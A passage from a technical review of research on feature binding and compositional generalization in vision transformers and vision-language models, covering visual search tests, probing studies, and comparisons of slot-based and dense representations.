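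In another test, the models had to list every object in a scene. A model shown a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, for instance, could report a yellow X. The models made more errors when a scene contained more such triplets. This is close to the specific evidence that the survey lacked, although the score counted every kind of error in the list, not just swapped features.

In the last test, which used analogies, the models saw a pair of objects and had to choose which of two other pairs had the same relations, such as "same shape, different colour". GPT-4v answered 91% correctly when all three pairs were in one image and 99% when each pair had its own image. Its accuracy at naming all the features rose from 85% to 100%. Claude solved every problem in both conditions. Gemini named all the features correctly in both, but solved only 56% and 60% of the analogies, compared with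 50% for guessing. Gemini's difficulty, at least, must therefore have been something other than binding features to objects.

### Do the errors imply compositional codes?

Campbell and colleagues infer from these results that the models have compositional codes, perhaps because their large and varied training data forced them to generalize. A model with compositional codes uses the same code for "red" whatever the object is, so the features of different objects can interfere. If a model instead had a dedicated code for every combination of features, a red square and a green circle would activate different codes and could not interfere, yet the models do seem to confuse objects.

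This argument is compatible with the survey's claim that a lack of binding prevents compositional understanding, because the argument is about features and the survey's claim is about whole objects. A network can have compositional features and still be unable to keep objects apart, as the fruit code shows.

Researchers still disagree about what networks learn when they have no binding mechanism. Greff and colleagues, citing Bowers's work, expected them to learn dedicated units, whereas Campbell and his co-authors infer that they learn shared features. Binding errors alone can't settle this, because O'Reilly and Busby's units, each shared by several combinations, could also cause interference.

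If the argument is right, a model that learns to avoid binding errors simply by training on scenes with many objects should do so by giving up its compositional codes, and should then generalize worse. Campbell and his co-authors therefore recommended either representing objects in separate slots or processing them one at a time.

Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) followed this up with small open models in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*. They first compared Qwen2.5-VL's internal codes for single coloured letters. Letters that shared either colour or shape had partly similar codes. The overall pattern correlated at 0.93 with the pattern expected from compositional codes and at 0.63 with the pattern expected from dedicated codes.

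They then trained two versions of the model. One learned to give the answer directly, and the other learned to point to the objects first by listing each one's coordinates, shape and colour. Both learned to find a single target among 50 objects almost perfectly, but only the pointing version stayed that accurate when there were several targets, which should have made the task easier. For counting, they trained both versions on at most ten objects and tested them on 11 to 15. The pointing version generalized well, while the direct version's accuracy fell to 0% for larger counts, perhaps partly because it had never learned to give an answer above ten. On real photographs, both had trouble even with familiar numbers of objects.

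Pointing resembles the survey's sequential slots, because the model handles one object at a time. It needs no new architecture, but it does need training examples that list the objects and their coordinates, and Haputhanthri and colleagues doubt this is feasible for a broad range of tasks.

### Newer models

Small models that answer without reasoning first still fail on crowded displays. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Attention?*, asked 1,250 people and three lightweight Google models from 2025 to find a solid yellow square or cube among up to 256 items. The models erred less than 5% of the time when the target had a unique colour. When only a combination of features distinguished the target, they erred 40–50% of the time on the harder searches with many items, which is close to guessing.

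Binding explains only part of this. In the simplest conjunction task, the models mostly reported targets that were not there, as one would expect if they mixed up features. In the hardest 3D task, they mostly missed targets. They also missed about half the targets in a task that requires no binding, where the 255 other items differed from the target only in having a textured surface. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models fall back on a default answer when a display gets too complex.

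Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, ran a similar test on more capable models. The target was a red T among red Ls and black Ts. Every model was perfect when only the target was red. With 32 items in the harder version, the results were:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% |
| o4-mini | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, without extended thinking | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with extended thinking | 98% |
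| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% |

People scored about 98% on comparable tasks, so the best models matched them on displays of this size. The weaker models' errors were nearly all misses. Binding errors in Treisman's sense, such as combining the red of an L with the shape of a black T, would have led these models to report red Ts that were not there, so their failures may not have been of this kind.

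The newer models reached the same accuracy in different ways. When the target was present, GPT-5.5 wrote about five more tokens of reasoning for each additional item, much as people take longer to search a larger display. Claude Opus 4.8 typically wrote only about five tokens in total, so it did not have to go through the objects one by one in writing, whatever it did internally.

Opus failed a task that people find easy. It had to say whether any bar in a set was tilted, and it answered correctly in only 51 of the 100 trials where all the bars were vertical. GPT-5.5 got all 100 right. This was not a binding error either, because the task involves only one feature, orientation.

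Wick used only 25 images per condition, all simple letters or bars. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026), from the same month, describes vision-language models as markedly worse at binding than the brain. That is out of date for the best models on displays like Wick's, but it may still hold for crowded natural scenes, which Wick did not test.

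## 2025 and 2026: does binding arise from training alone?

DINO's features had already suggested that ordinary training can teach a network to group the parts of an image. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* They set out to challenge the view that vision transformers lack a mechanism for grouping features dynamically and flexibly, and they cite the survey for that view. Greff and colleagues were less blunt about self-attention, which they called a kind of soft binding, but they were similarly pessimistic about images.

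### Do ordinary networks bind?

A vision transformer can group patches only through relations between them. Li and colleagues therefore looked for a signal that indicates whether two patches belong to the same object. They used a probe, a small classifier that they trained on the network's internal activity. It takes the codes x and y of two patches and calculates

P(same object) = σ(xᵀWy + b)

Here W and b are learned, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The formula multiplies features of one patch by features of the other, much as self-attention does when it calculates its weights. The probe was trained on photographs with labelled object outlines. In most pairs, the two patches belong to different objects, so a probe that always predicted "different" would be right 72.6% of the time.

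| Network | What it learned to do | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Give matching codes to different views of an image | 90.2% |
| Supervised | Name the main object | 84.2% |
| CLIP | Match images with captions | 82.9% |
| MAE | Fill in hidden patches | 76.3% |

All four are large vision transformers, so the architecture alone does not produce the signal. MAE had the weakest signal, even though it learns by predicting hidden patches from visible ones. This fits poorly with the survey's proposal to find objects by how well their parts predict one another. MAE's signal may be weak because reconstructing pixels mostly rewards accurate colours, as Seitzer and his co-authors suspected.

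The signal reflected more than object class, because a probe that classified each patch and then compared the classes did worse. In a test picture with two identical red cars, DINOv2's middle layers distinguished the cars, while later layers increasingly grouped all red cars together.

To find out whether the signal matters, Li and colleagues shuffled the part of the code that the probe reads among the patches of an image. The score for outlining individual objects fell from 35.1 to 28.2. When they gave all patches of an object the same average signal, the score rose to 37.0. Shuffling also increased the error on DINO's own training task, which suggests that the network learns to group patches because grouping helps with that task. But this conclusion depends on the probe separating the grouping signal cleanly from the rest of the code. If it doesn't, the shuffling may have damaged other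 information too. Li and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, and also that they studied only patches and did not establish a causal link between binding and performance on other tasks.

The average accuracy also masks lower accuracy on large objects. In *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, Singal (2026) found that the signal weakens as the distance between patches grows. As a result, a probe recognized 97.5% of same-object pairs on small objects but only 61.6% on the largest.

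### From patches to features

Grouping patches is not yet the same as assigning colours and shapes to the right objects. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* proposes a measure for the latter, namely the information a representation Z carries about which objects O are present, beyond what follows from knowing which features F are present:

I(O; Z | F) = H(O | F) − H(O | Z, F)

H is the uncertainty in bits. In the fruit example, the features red, green, apple and pear leave two possible scenes. If both are equally likely, the uncertainty is 1 bit. A representation that identifies the correct scene carries the full 1 bit of information. If a representation only makes one scene three times as likely as the other, 0.81 bits of uncertainty remain, so it carries 0.19 bits, or 19% of the total.

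The main experiment used DINOv2-Large and images of 18 coloured shapes. Knowing only the features in such an image leaves about 33 bits of uncertainty. The summary token, a single vector for the whole image, held 42% of the missing information, while the patch codes together held 94%.

The summary token resembles the fruit example, since all the objects have to share one vector. It still scored well above zero, so its code must be richer than a plain sum of features. The patch codes came close to a perfect score, but the shapes in these images never overlapped. Most patches would have shown part of at most one shape, so position alone could keep the objects apart, as it does in the survey's spatial slots. Occlusion made binding harder in 3D scenes, where a code that combined the summary token with the average of the patch codes held 59% of the information when objects hid little of one another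 and 45% when they hid more. The measure also captures only what a probe can decode, which may be more than the network uses.

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, studied how a vision-language model binds features to objects. They showed Qwen2-VL-7B an image of several coloured shapes and had it complete a caption that described all but one of them. In the middle layers, the model's activity mainly reflected the position of the missing object. In later layers, it reflected the object's colour and shape. The model appears to locate the object first and then use its position to look up its features.

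Assouel and her co-authors checked this with a simpler task, in which the model had to name the colour of one of four objects. When they swapped the position codes of that object and another, the model tended to name the other object's colour, and the intervention scored 93–99% for effectiveness. Position codes, which nobody built into the model, therefore do a similar job to Smolensky's roles, because they mark which features go together, whatever those features are.

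However, these codes are less reliable when objects resemble one another. With 16 objects in a grid, the model was 79% accurate when the objects were as distinct as possible and 59% accurate when they shared four colours and four shapes. The position codes were weaker in the second case, and replacing them with average codes from the first case raised accuracy to 70%, recovering about half of the loss. Weak position codes therefore cause a good part of the errors that Campbell and colleagues had described. It is still unclear why the codes weaken, and Assouel and colleagues tested only one model.

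### Slots against dense features

Built-in slots might still bind better than ordinary training does. In *Lost in the Slots*, Dev, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) compared the two with tests organized by the survey's three parts. They connected vision networks to language models using either slots or dense features (the vision network's codes for all image patches). They trained every combination in the same way to answer questions about images.

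Dense features scored higher than slots on almost every test. The gap was especially large on RefCOCO, which tests whether a model can locate the object that a phrase describes. With the language model Phi-4, dense DINOv2 features scored 65.5, while slots from FT-DINO, which adapts DINOv2 to finding objects, scored 43.9. On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is in the picture, the scores were closer, at 86.8 and 82.5. Increasing the number of slots from 7 to 64 or 144 helped little. A stronger language model didn't close the gap either. The RefCOCO gap was 24 points with the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 28 points with the 7-billion-parameter version.

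Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026) used a similar set-up in a concurrent study, *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, and reached a more favourable conclusion. They call slots "competitive" with DINOv2 because 7 slots came fairly close to DINOv2's 196 patch codes. On VQAv2, a general test of answering questions about photographs, their best slot method scored 69.9% and DINOv2 scored 74.9%, while a model given noise instead of an image scored 45.8%. Some slot methods did better than DINOv2 on questions such as how many objects would remain if someone removed two, but only with the smaller of two language models.

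The two studies disagree more about how to interpret the results than about the results themselves. Singh and colleagues also found that slots had lower absolute accuracy, including on a test of choosing the right caption over one with, for example, swapped attributes (83.2% against 88.1%). This matters because slots are supposed to help with such combinations. Singh and colleagues' comparison with DINOv2 also leaves out RefCOCO. Slots seem to perform well for the amount of data they pass to the language model, but neither study shows that they bind better overall.

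Dev and colleagues then asked where slots fall short. To test segregation, they used the probe from Li's study to judge whether two patches belonged to the same object, and compared its answers with the slots' grouping. The probe was right more often on small objects (79.2% against 69.8% for FT-DINO) and medium ones, but FT-DINO was right more often on large ones (75.4% against 71.1%). This fits Singal's finding that the signal in dense features fades with distance. The comparison also gives dense features an advantage, because the probe was trained on labelled outlines and the slots were not. It shows that dense features contain information about which patches belong together, but not that a network could form objects from it without such help, which is what Greff and colleagues wanted.

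Another difference is that dense features do not fix a single division of the scene. A user can get finer or coarser groups by changing how similar two patches must be to count as parts of one object. Greff and colleagues wanted the network to make this adjustment itself.

Singh and colleagues found that FT-DINO was better than an older method at finding objects but worse at answering questions, so better segregation does not guarantee better answers. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues had already argued in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) that success at finding objects is weak evidence of progress toward the field's broader aims, such as generalizing to new kinds of scene.

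To separate the two factors, Dev and his co-authors kept each method's division of the image but replaced the contents of every slot with the average of the original DINOv2 features in that region. With contents produced the same way, the better division scored higher on CV-Bench, a set of visual questions (58.5% against 56.2%). This supports the survey's view that segregation matters. The averages also beat FT-DINO's own slots, which scored 55.5%. So FT-DINO found the objects well, but its slots represented them poorly. Slots in general may not have this weakness, because the older method's slots were about as good as the averages at identifying the kind of object.

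Dense features did not prevent errors either. When Dev and colleagues blacked out everything in an image that a question did not mention, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL on POPE rose from 78.7% to 81.9%. Accuracy improved by a similar amount when they left the codes for the relevant objects unchanged and replaced only the background codes, so much of the interference must arise in the language model. They count these errors as binding failures, and some may be, but a model that overlooks a remote control in a cluttered room has not necessarily assigned the remote's features to another object.

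### New combinations of familiar features

The survey's larger claim was about systematic generalization, for which the variety of training data matters more than the amount. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained networks from scratch on simple images, controlling which combinations of properties, such as colour and shape, the networks were trained on. In a basic test, each property had three values, and training paired each value with two of the other property's three values. The networks were almost perfect on these combinations. On the missing ones, accuracy dropped by 27–95%, although in every dataset the drop for at least one property was only 3–17%.

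Training on four times as many images of the same combinations still left drops of 60–80%. Networks did better when the training images included more colours, shapes and other values, and more combinations of them. Once networks had seen over three quarters of the combinations, they were more than 90% accurate on the rest in most datasets.

With this variety, the networks' codes also became close to additive, so that the code for a red square was roughly a code for "red" plus a code for "square". A network with such a code can work out a combination it has never seen:

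blue square = blue circle + red square − red circle

Uselis and colleagues prove that if the code is perfectly additive and the codes for individual values are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough to classify all the others. The pretrained DINO and CLIP networks only partly had this structure. They generalized better than networks trained from scratch, but still improved when the classifier on top of them was trained on more varied combinations.

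Each of these images contained only one object, so the networks could not have confused the features of different objects. The superposition catastrophe therefore does not explain the failures, though the survey did list separate codes for independent properties among its requirements. The remedy also has the limitation that Campbell and colleagues pointed out: an additive code, like the fruit code, becomes ambiguous when several objects appear together.

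A built-in bias can also help. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 vision models on six datasets. Almost all were perfect on familiar combinations, but in most cases accuracy fell as the test images shared fewer properties with the closest training images. A new design biased towards separating properties improved accuracy by 23.43% over standard networks. It used only 16% more parameters, whereas giving every property its own subnetwork added 600%. This supports the survey's general point that architecture matters, but the bias separates properties such as colour and size rather than objects.

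In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) compared slots built on DINOv2 with DINOv2's dense features. A second network used one or the other to answer questions about scenes with three to six objects. They held back 20% of the possible objects, such as a particular shape in a particular size and material, and trained on the rest or on a smaller share.

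When the second network was small, slots were better in eight of nine settings, by up to 12.3 percentage points. With a larger one, dense features were better by 0.8 to 3.5 points when training had covered many combinations, and slots were better by at most 0.4 points when it had covered few. Slots also needed fewer training images. They therefore help most when data or computing power is limited, and the survey predicted that object representations would reduce the need for data.

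Kapl and colleagues also gave the second network a correct list of every object's properties in place of an image representation, which amounts to perfect segregation and representation. On one dataset, its accuracy on new combinations was almost 100% after the most varied training, but it struggled to reach 80% after the least varied. Even with the objects already separated, the network needed varied examples to learn how to use them. Greff and colleagues would call this a problem of composition, and it means that slots alone cannot be expected to produce systematic generalization.

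In language, the evidence has moved further from the survey's diagnosis, as the 2025 conclusion of Griffiths, Lake and colleagues indicates. Lake himself had worked with Marco Baroni on a test of the kind the survey cited, in which a network had to turn written commands into actions and then handle new combinations.

Earlier work described by Assouel and colleagues also found a possible mechanism for binding: language models add a kind of index to their codes for words. When a model reads that Alice lives in Shanghai and Bob lives in Paris, these indices link each person to the right city, and altering them could make the model mix up the pairs. Language models learned this without slots, but text comes already divided into words, so the finding is only weak evidence about segregation.
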